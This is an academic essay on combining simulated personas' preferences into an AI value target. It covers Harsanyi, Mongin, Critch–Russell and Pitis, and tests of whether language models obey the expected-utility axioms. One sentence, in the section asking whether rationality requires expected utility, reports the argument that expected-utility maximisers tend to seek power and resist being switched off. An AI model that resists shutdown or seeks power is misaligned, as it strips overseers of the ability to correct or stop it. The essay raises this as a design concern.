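A compromise is possible, but it gives up both of Harsanyi's premises, Pareto indifference and independence. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that scores a lottery under several sets of weights and keeps the lowest score. With the weights in their illustration, a coin toss after which two people both win or both lose scores 0.5. A toss that exactly one of them wins scores 0.4, and giving the prize outright to either of them scores 0.3. The rule rewards equal results as well as equal chances. Pareto indifference would rank the two tosses equally, because each person has an even chance of winning in both. Independence would rank the second toss equally with giving the prize outright.

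### Epstein and Segal's alternative

Epstein and Segal keep strong Pareto and expected utility for individuals, but weaken independence for the group. They replace it with two conditions:

1. **Mixture symmetry.** If the group is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between a lottery that gives p with probability a and q otherwise, and one that gives q with probability a and p otherwise. For example, a one-third chance of the library and a two-thirds chance of the skate park is as good as the reverse.
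2. **Randomisation preference.** If the group is indifferent between p and q, while somebody prefers p and somebody else prefers q, then the group prefers a fair toss between them to either.

Together with continuity, these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of the personas' expected utilities represents the group's preferences. The function must rise with each person's utility, and it must rank an even mixture of two equally good but different utility points above both. Epstein and Segal give a family of examples that treat everyone alike:

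$$W = A\sum_i u_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} u_iu_j, \qquad 0 \le A < 1$$

Here uᵢ is person i's expected utility, measured on a common scale with a fixed zero. For n people, W ranks options in the same way as

$$\text{mean}^2 - K \times \text{variance}, \qquad K = \frac{1-A}{n-1+A}$$

The variance measures how far apart people's expected utilities are. As A approaches 1, K approaches 0 and the ranking approaches the one given by the mean. With two people and A = 0, the rule multiplies their expected utilities. At A = 0.5, K is 1/3 and the toss scores 0.25, the library 0.17 and the hall 0.16. A developer can therefore value fair chances and still rank the library above the hall.

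One practical advantage of the plain product over the mean is that it doesn't need a common unit. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, every product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. But the product does need a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities, the library scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the hall scores 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so the library now beats the hall. A zero also works as a veto, because one persona with an expected utility of zero brings the whole product to zero, even on a panel of 200.

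Epstein and Segal argue that a group whose target values coin tosses need not toss for ever, because it should remember the chances people have already had. Suppose the coin lands in favour of the library. If the group ignores the first toss, the product gives the library a score of 0 and a new toss 0.25, so the group should toss again, and again after that. If it remembers the first toss, it scores each remaining option together with the half chance of a skate park that didn't come up. Accepting the library then gives Ann and Ben each an overall chance of one half, for a score of 0.25. A second toss gives Ann an overall chance of one quarter and Ben three quarters, for a score of about 0.19, so the group should accept the library.

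The answer is coherent, but it makes an option's value depend on the past. A developer who stores one number for each outcome can't implement it, because the library's score would change with the chances people had before.

### The engineering defence

A developer might reply that this debate doesn't matter in practice, because the target is a utility function and the model will choose whatever has the highest expected value under it. The premise would then hold by construction.

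For such a model the reply is correct, and a developer who also wants to respect unanimity then has to use a weighted sum.

However, the commitment needs a defence, because if fairness does require the toss, a system that can't value the toss has a design flaw. The developer could program the model to toss a coin whenever two options tie, but exact ties are rare. If Ann's gain from the library were 1.01 and Ben's from the skate park 1, the library would have the highest mean utility and the model would always choose it, even though a fair toss would still maximise the product of expected utilities.

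The defence doesn't cover training a model to match choice probabilities, as Mazeika and colleagues do with their simulated assembly. A model trained this way should sometimes give the less popular answer, which a maximiser would never do.

The votes themselves can also violate independence. Ann votes for the library over the hall and Ben votes for the hall over the library, so they split evenly. They also split evenly between the skate park and the hall. If an even split counts as indifference, independence requires the group to be indifferent between the hall and a coin toss between the library and the skate park. But Ann and Ben both vote for the coin toss over the hall, giving it 100% of the vote.

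Vote shares can even form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. If three personas rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x.

In fact, the training loss in the assembly pipeline is closer to the product than to the sum. Suppose each persona gets a utility of 1 if the model gives its preferred answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "A" with probability P, every persona that voted for A has an expected utility of P, and every other persona has 1 − P. For n personas of which a share p voted for A, the product of their expected utilities is

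$$P^{np}(1-P)^{n(1-p)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the product of expected utilities, dividing by n and changing the sign gives the loss −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P). Minimising this loss on a question therefore maximises the product, which happens at P = p. Maximising the sum would mean always giving the majority's answer. Training on vote shares thus gives the minority a chance of getting its answer in proportion to its size, similar to Diamond's coin. But the model draws again each time someone asks, so a user who dislikes the answer can repeat the question.

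A defender could treat the randomness as noise around a proper utility function. Tan and colleagues describe the usual model of this kind, Boltzmann rationality, in which

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The parameter β runs from 0, which gives random choice, towards infinity, which gives perfect maximisation. With β = 1, choosing A two times in three corresponds to a utility advantage of log 2, or about 0.69. Fitting a utility function this way works for a mean-utility target, because the developer starts from one averaged function, but it can't work for vote shares that form a cycle. Even with a mean-utility target, the premise holds by construction only if the developer then runs a system that maximises the fitted function. A chat model that samples its answers doesn't do this, and training it on questions without lotteries gives it no direct practice in weighing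 risks.

### Does rationality require expected utility?

Tan and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems needn't maximise expected utility. The main argument against this is the money pump, a series of trades that an incoherent agent would accept one by one and be certain to end up worse off. Tan and colleagues treat the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book as the most extensive version of this argument. Gustafsson first argues that preferences must be complete, then uses completeness to argue for the other axioms, including independence.

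The pump is meant to exploit an agent that has no preference between the library and the skate park but isn't indifferent either. The agent might swap the library for the skate park, and then the skate park for a library with shorter hours, which is worse than what it started with. Elliott Thornley replies, and Tan and colleagues agree, that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the library with full hours, it would refuse the one with shorter hours.

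Epstein and Segal make the same move about the coin, where the agent also takes account of options that are no longer available. Gustafsson's argument requires a choice to depend only on what is still ahead. Much of the case for imposing expected utility on a group rests on this requirement, which seems weaker for groups than for individuals. If Ben complains that he never had a chance, his complaint is about the past, but it is at least relevant.

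Tan and colleagues add two reasons for not building a maximiser even if it is possible. Many people have no settled preference between some of their values, and a model with complete preferences would push them towards outcomes they haven't yet judged to be better. Maximisers of a wide range of utility functions also tend to seek power and resist being switched off. Tan and colleagues prefer systems with coherent preferences within a task and none beyond it. If they are right, the developer can't treat maximisation as a neutral engineering assumption.

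They then criticise aggregation itself, because a majority's preference for excluding others can lead to unjust results and because planning to satisfy everybody's preferences at once is too hard to compute. They also doubt that developers with competing interests would all adopt one aggregate target. The objections about planning and competing developers apply mainly to a single system that runs much of society, and less to a persona panel that sets the values of one chat assistant. The objection about majorities applies to both.

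Giving up completeness doesn't by itself eliminate weighted sums. Mongin and Pivato cite work by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, who extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences and replaced the single weighted sum with a set of them. A target of this kind might rank one option above another only if the first has the higher total for every weight on Ann from half of Ben's to twice Ben's. It would rank the toss above the hall and leave the library and the skate park unranked against each other. So the criticism of completeness supports leaving some options unranked, but only the criticism of independence supports replacing weighted sums with a different formula.

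### Which compromises do people prefer?

Tan and colleagues suggest contractualist methods as an alternative to summing. Contractualists look for terms that everyone involved could agree to, and the product of utilities is a standard way to formalise this in bargaining theory. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people judge compromises by the product or the sum of utilities.

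They asked adults in the United States to help a local health department choose among three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals lowered the cost of a medical visit, cut waiting or travel times, or added years of life. In one scenario, they reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
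| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise". Some saw only text, while others also saw a bar chart whose area tracks the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume tracks the product, or both. In each of these four conditions, 102 people took part, and Moore and colleagues collected 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagree.

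When people saw charts, 67% to 76% of their answers matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Even people who saw only the chart designed around the sum preferred the product. With text alone, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. The text-only result is less reliable, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of text-only answers picked it, and guessing would give 33%. The product also did better than maximin and a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever their recommendations differed.

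This is good evidence that people don't simply add up the quantities in front of them. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi, because dollars and minutes aren't vNM utilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each person's vNM utility were the logarithm of the money they saved, the proposal with the largest product of savings would also have the largest value of Harsanyi's unweighted sum. In the scenario above, the third proposal has the largest sum of utilities if the second $50 off a bill is worth less than half as much to someone as the first $50. That would be a steep drop for a medical bill, so concern for equality probably explains some of the answers too.

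The proposals' outcomes were also certain, so the study can't show whether people would multiply before or after taking expectations, or whether they would break independence to give everyone a fair chance. Still, a designer who wants a compromise that people will accept should worry about a target that adds up quantities people would rather see spread evenly.

The two rules don't often conflict. They picked different winners in 17% of scenarios with random numbers. In Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday dilemmas and the values at stake in them, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. In Moral Machine, a large study of dilemmas for self-driving cars, they disagreed in 0.7% of cases.

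Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, it often failed to choose it. On scenarios limited to the amounts 1, 51 and 101, it beat chance only when the prompt spelled out the steps for computing the product. Newer models may do better, but a developer who plans to ask personas directly for a fair compromise should first check their answers against cases like these.

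## What if the personas disagree about facts?

Harsanyi's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. A fair coin toss between the library and the skate park qualifies, because Ann and Ben agree on the odds. But panel questions often name a policy, such as a national carbon tax, without stating its effects. Each persona then judges those effects by its own beliefs, so its answer mixes what it wants with what it expects to happen.

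### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a carbon tax will pay for new public programmes (s) if one party wins the next election, and for income tax cuts (t) if the other wins. Ann wants the programmes and Ben wants the tax cuts. Each expects the party they agree with to win. Without the carbon tax, both have a utility of 0.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of s: new programmes | 1 | −1 |
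| Utility of t: income tax cuts | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of s | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of the carbon tax | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both personas favour the carbon tax, but no shared probability for s would make both of them want it. If they shared a probability p, Ann's expected gain would be 2p − 1 and Ben's would be 1 − 2p, so one would expect to lose what the other expected to gain. At p = ½, both would expect 0.

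A developer who asks only about the tax gets 0.6 from each persona, and so a mean of 0.6. If the developer averages the personas' utilities for the consequences instead, both s and t have a mean of 0, and the tax is worth 0 whatever the odds. The difference arises because the personas' beliefs are correlated with their values. Let qᵢ(e) be persona i's probability for event e, and xₑ the outcome of the policy if e happens. With bars for averages over the n personas,

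$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_e q_i(e)\,U_i(x_e) = \sum_e \bar q(e)\,\bar U(x_e) + \sum_e \mathrm{Cov}\big(q(e),\,U(x_e)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the policy's value under average beliefs and average utilities. The second is the covariance, across personas, between how likely they think an event is and how much they like its result. For Ann and Ben, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. The second term is zero if beliefs and values vary independently across the panel. That independence seems unlikely when a prompt assigns each persona a political party, since party affects both.

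### Mongin's impossibility theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to events with no agreed probabilities. In his framework, an option assigns an outcome to each event. Anyone whose preferences over all such options satisfy his axioms acts as if they gave each outcome a utility and each event a probability, then chose the option with the highest expected utility. Economists call this subjective expected utility.

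Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, asked whether a group can satisfy Savage's axioms, as its members do, while respecting unanimity. Under these axioms, each individual and the group have one utility function and one set of probabilities. Mongin also required either the individuals' probabilities or their utilities to be independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Under Pareto indifference, the group must then have the same probabilities or the same utilities as one of the individuals. Under strong Pareto, if everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, no group preference meets these conditions unless all the individuals share the same utilities or the same probabilities.

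We can see the conflict by adding an outcome r, a fall in global poverty, to which both Ann and Ben give a utility of 1. Mongin and Pivato explain that the first step of the proof resembles Harsanyi's. The group's value for any option is a times Ann's expected utility plus b times Ben's, with each calculated from that persona's own beliefs. Let q be the group's probability that the first party wins. Now consider two options that change nothing unless that party wins. If it does, one brings about r and the other brings about s. Their values to the group are

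$$q(a+b) = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad q(a-b) = 0.8a - 0.2b$$

Adding the equations gives 2qa = 1.6a, and subtracting them gives 2qb = 0.4b. So the group must give the first party a probability of 0.8 if Ann has any weight and 0.2 if Ben has any, which means Ann and Ben can't both have weight.

The agreement about poverty matters because, if s, t and no change were the only outcomes, a group with Ann's values and a probability of 0.9 for s would satisfy strong Pareto, with a weight of 7/6 on Ann and 1/6 on Ben. This would be an odd compromise, because the group would be more confident than Ann about the point on which Ben disagrees with her.

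Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if we replace Savage's version of independence with statewise dominance, so rejecting expected utility for the group because of Diamond's example would not by itself avoid it. Peitler and Schlag list four utilitarian ways to avoid the conflict, three of which weaken the Pareto principle.

Larger panels can sometimes avoid the conflict, because Mongin's result allows solutions when neither the probabilities nor the utilities are independent. Suppose we add two more personas, one with Ann's values and Ben's beliefs and the other with Ben's values and Ann's beliefs. The covariance between values and beliefs is then zero, so the sum of the four expected utilities is four times the expected utility from average beliefs and average values. Equal weights therefore satisfy every premise. A developer who relies on this has to check that values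 and beliefs are uncorrelated on the panel.

### Should such agreement bind the group?

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the Pareto principle is the premise to give up. He calls it "spurious unanimity" when people agree on a preference but not on the reasons for it.

He starts from the claim that whoever ranks options for a group needs reasons for the ranking. People's preferences aren't reasons by themselves, because they may express mere tastes or overlook important consequences. The reasons for the group's ranking therefore have to come from the individuals' own reasons. If those conflict, as Ann's and Ben's do, they give no guidance without a further principle for deciding between them. The group is then obliged neither to adopt the carbon tax nor to reject it.

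Mongin illustrates this with a poor country that could have a bridge to its richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens consider their way of life backward and hope the bridge will bring in enough goods and people to end it. The rest value that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. All the citizens want the bridge, and an international organisation is eager to build it. Mongin claims that the citizens' unanimity gives the organisation no reason to pay for it.

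Democracies respect votes without asking for reasons. Mongin argues that votes get this authority from a principle separate from the Pareto principle, that political decisions must originate with the people. Citizens can unanimously elect a president whom none of them likes best, and the result would still be legitimate. So a developer who appeals to democratic authority needs an argument that simulated votes have it, because the Pareto principle doesn't provide one.

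A more serious difficulty is that people rarely agree exactly on probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks a tax has a 90% chance of cutting emissions, Ben thinks it has a 60% chance, and both value success at 1 and failure at −1. Both favour the tax for much the same reason, so it would be strange to dismiss their agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. A shared probability of 75% would justify the tax for both Ann and Ben, but no shared probability could justify both personas' support for the tax in the election example.

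### Averaging beliefs and values separately

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) limit the Pareto principle in another way, requiring Pareto indifference only between options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions (up to a constant) and the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

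Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines what the group should believe about disputed ones. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Each individual is indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Because individuals in Savage's framework can divide events as finely as they like, the group's probability for any event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it. This dependence preserves mixtures, and the rest of the argument is similar to the proof of Harsanyi's theorem.

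Averaging utilities can overrule a unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, dying −5 and no duel 0. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. But whoever wins, the average of their utilities is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so a group that averages utilities ranks the duel below no duel, whatever it believes about the men's skill. They argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should stop it.

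The theorem doesn't by itself guarantee that any weights are positive or equal. The weights on beliefs may also differ from the weights on values. For example, a developer could give every persona's values equal weight but give more weight to the beliefs of those who know more about tax policy.

Mongin and Pivato object that agreement on probabilities may itself be misleading. Their example has three possible states, which we can picture as places where a water pipe may have failed. Everyone starts with a 49% probability for the east end, 2% for the middle and 49% for the west end. Ann then inspects the west end and Ben the east end, and neither finds a fault. Each now gives the uninspected end a probability of about 96% and the middle about 4%. Both want to dig at the two ends and agree that this has about a 96% chance of success, so under the restricted Pareto principle the group should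 do it. But their combined findings rule out both ends, so the fault must be in the middle. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance".

This objection has less force for a persona panel, because the personas haven't observed anything. A single language model supplies all their answers, so their beliefs usually differ because their prompts do. But for the same reason, averaging their beliefs doesn't pool independent evidence the way averaging real witnesses' beliefs might.

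People may also be unsure of their own probabilities, in which case a range describes their beliefs better than a single number. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier result by Danan and colleagues for this case. When they apply unanimity where people share the same tastes, utilities still combine as a weighted sum, and each probability distribution in the group's range must be a weighted average of distributions that the individuals consider possible.

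### Weights that shift with the evidence

Critch and Russell keep the full Pareto principle and let the group's weights change. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. The robot will see the colour before it decides.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, in effect a bet. But a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't make that bet. If the weights are roughly equal, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, that person always gets the whole cake.

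Critch and Russell prove that an agent's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, only if it weights each principal's expected utility by

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{what the agent has observed})$$

where wᵢ is the principal's initial weight and Pᵢ the probability that the principal gave to those observations in advance, given the agent's actions. The agent also has to judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. If all the principals have the same beliefs, the evidence changes every weight by the same factor, and we are back to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

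Averaging stated preferences about the carbon tax matches this rule before any evidence arrives, because each persona's utility for the tax already includes its own beliefs. But to stay Pareto-optimal, judged by the personas' own beliefs, the target would have to change after the election. If the first party won, Ann's weight would rise to four times Ben's on every later question, including the library. A target that developers fix during training can't change this way, and a correct election forecast seems a poor reason to give Ann more say over the library.

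Mongin would call Alice and Bob's agreement spurious, but Critch and Russell have a practical reason to respect it. They want rival companies or states to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and each side is more likely to join if it expects to gain. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Neither point applies to the usual persona panel, because the personas have no rival system to build and answer without hearing from one another.

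Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, criticises a later version of this approach by Desai and colleagues. If the agent knows more than its principals, honouring their bets can leave them worse off overall. For instance, a robot that already knows the cake is red would produce a total utility of 30 by honouring the bet and 40 by splitting the cake. Pitis suggests trying to unify the probabilities first. One way is to work out what each principal would prefer given the agent's probabilities, though this can differ from what they say they prefer.

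### Different time preferences

Fixed weights also fail when people agree about the facts but discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each further day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by 10%. The values of four plans, adding up both objectives, are:

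| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But an agent that applies the same weights tomorrow faces the same table and plays again, so it never starts work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If Harsanyi's premises hold, every individual's preferences count, and nobody's preference between future plans changes just because time has passed, then the group can't combine objectives with different discount rates. Letting the reward depend on the past solves this. From today's point of view, work tomorrow keeps 90% of its value and play keeps 50%, so the weight on work relative to play should grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day. With those weights, the agent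 starts work on the second day, as planned.

The same difficulty could arise if a retired persona and a 20-year-old on the panel discount the benefits of a carbon tax differently. Averaging their answers today doesn't determine how the model should weigh them in ten years. A developer could impose a common discount rate, but Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct one.

### What a panel designer could do

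The simplest remedy is to state the consequences in the question. The developer could ask about a carbon tax whose revenue pays for income tax cuts, instead of just a carbon tax. Ann would now oppose it and Ben would support it, so their disagreement would be visible. The developer could also state the odds of each consequence, which would make the policy a lottery of the kind Harsanyi's theorem covers.

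Specifying a policy's consequences in the questions takes work, and it gives more influence to whoever writes them. If a policy has five uncertain consequences, each with two possible outcomes, there are 32 versions to ask about. Describing only the likeliest version would build the developer's forecast into the target. A persona may also ignore the stated facts and answer from its usual beliefs, so the developer should ask it afterwards what it expects to happen. No description is complete, either. Mongin and Pivato cite an argument by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that what counts as a consequence in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, a persona told only that a policy includes "income tax cuts" still has to guess who will get them.

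Alternatively, the developer could ask each persona for its probability for s and, separately, for its utilities for s, t and no change. The developer would then average the probabilities and average the utilities, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do. This requires several answers instead of one. A panel with new personas for every question, like Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly, could estimate average beliefs and average values, but it couldn't show whether a particular agreement was spurious, because that requires the same persona to answer both kinds of question.

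The developer would then have to decide whether the average belief is worth using. Mazeika and colleagues prompt the model to keep to each profile's biases, so an average would include factual errors the developer had asked for. Combining the personas' average values with the best available forecast would often be better. The developer would then use the same probabilities for everyone's utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. But the target could rank a policy below an alternative even though every persona had said it wanted that policy, and the developer would have to defend the forecast to people who don't believe it.

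## Do personas' preferences obey the expected-utility axioms?

Even when everyone accepts the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem covers a persona only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the four expected-utility axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means, for example, that if Ann ranks the library above the hall and the hall above no change, some lottery between the library and no change is exactly as good for her as the hall. A persona has a vNM utility if and only if it satisfies all four axioms, so the developer has no vNM utility to add up for a persona that violates any of them.

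### How to test the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on questions written for each axiom. The models could answer A, B or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Sample question | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The answer depends on the order, or the model declines to compare |
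| Transitivity | All three pairs from: a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs one, a silence that costs one | The answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each with $10 otherwise | The preference reverses |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

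The sample question for independence is easier than it looks, because a model can pass by understanding the question and following the instruction in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, because the experimenters needed a known ranking. Anyone who wants more money will prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, whatever they think about risk.

People violate independence in choices with a different structure, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a simple version, you first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. You then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the chance of $4,000 in the second. But the second pair is just the first pair with each option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference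 both times. If nothing has a utility of 0, the two choices imply

$$U(3000) > 0.8\,U(4000) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,U(3000) < 0.2\,U(4000)$$

The second inequality implies that U(3000) is less than 0.8 U(4000), which contradicts the first. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) lists the Allais paradox among the classic evidence that people depart from expected utility.

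### Models answering as themselves

Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing random triples of outcomes and checking whether a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. This is good evidence of transitivity, but the test may slightly overstate how consistent the models are. Cycles are more likely when outcomes are nearly tied, and many of the triples contain outcomes that differ greatly in value, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak.

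For completeness, they used a proxy, the average confidence of a model's choices, which rose with the model's general ability.

They also added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were one more outcome, and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the outcomes' fitted utilities. The average gap shrank as models became more capable, both for these lotteries and for ones with unstated odds, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", where the outcomes were victories by individual candidates.

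The utilities were fairly robust to changes in how the questions were presented. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

These tests covered models answering as themselves, not the simulated citizens. Each citizen cast a single vote, so the votes can't be checked for cycles, which would require three answers from the same persona. Mazeika and colleagues did fit utilities to simulated politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. So a name in the prompt can change the utilities a great deal, but these correlations don't measure whether any simulated politician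 values a lottery at its expected utility.

Newer models are steadier still. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered four recent models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and looked for the amount at which each model switched. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its content and in 31 ways that added an irrelevant sentence, for instance that a financial adviser would review the answer. Leaving out the most variable fifth of the versions, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by less than 0.01 tokens, and that of Claude Opus 5 by about 0.9. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures are spreads, so they show the opposite.)

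Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models have steadier attitudes to risk because they more often just calculate the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated most gambles as arithmetic problems and largely ignored what was at stake. But a steady attitude to risk isn't evidence that a model satisfies the independence axiom. Any single switching point fits some vNM utility function, and all the gambles had even odds, so they couldn't reveal an Allais pattern.

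*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing independence. It maps how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, ranks gambles over three outcomes. We can draw each gamble as a point in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes. If independence holds, gambles the model ranks equally lie on parallel straight lines. Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose, matched the model's preferences even qualitatively. Gemma 2 is old, so larger and newer models may fit expected utility better.

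### Do order effects mean indifference?

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders records a constant "A" as a 50–50 split between the two options. Utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices better for many models.

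Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. That seems right for their questions, since the models could have answered "Indifferent". In another of their tasks, a version of Olmo 3 7B that doesn't reason before answering seemed neutral between two bets because its answers mostly followed the order in which the bets appeared. An order effect can therefore also mean that the model hasn't engaged with the question.

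The model may also have no settled preference. Forced choices hide this because the model must answer every pair, so completeness holds by design. The usual way to tell indifference from a missing preference is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it had no settled preference, it might still answer "A" in both orders at $3,100. The steps to $10,000 and $1,000 are too large to distinguish the two cases. A developer could raise the amount in small steps for each persona. If the answers depended on the order of the options over a wide range of amounts, that would suggest incompleteness, although noise could produce the same pattern.

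### Evidence from persona prompts

No available study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the independence axiom directly on demographic personas, with Allais-type choices or any others. The closest studies test emotional personas or measure attitudes to risk.

Tak and colleagues told models to answer as a human who feels anger, joy, sadness or fear. Compliance with the axioms fell modestly, and it fell further when the prompt described a stronger emotion. Attitudes to risk changed much more. With a fear prompt, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B almost never gambled at any of the odds tested. With an anger prompt, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Someone who always takes the sure amount in such a test can satisfy all four axioms, so consistent answers don't show that a persona resembles a frightened person.

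Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used 400 invented personas, half of them men and half women, with two small models. They measured risk attitudes in three ways. First they asked the model to classify each persona as an investor. Then they had it answer as the persona and divide $10 between shares and government bonds. Finally, it chose between gambles and sure amounts as the persona, and they fitted prospect theory to the answers. In prospect theory, a gain of x has a value of $x^\alpha$, and a loss of the same size has a value of $-\lambda x^\beta$. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains, as they usually do for people. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

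| | Male personas | Female personas |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Invested in shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| Fitted α | 1.218 | 1.219 |
| Fitted λ | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The model has a strong stereotype about women and risk, but the stereotype hardly affects its choices between gambles. A developer would therefore find almost no difference between men and women in vNM utilities built from the gambles, but a huge one in the classifications. Both groups of personas also weigh losses about half as much as gains, unlike most people.

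Liu and colleagues also fitted a parameter for how much each persona distorts probabilities. This parameter is the most relevant to the independence axiom, because expected utility weights each outcome by its undistorted probability. However, they compared the groups only on the other parameters.

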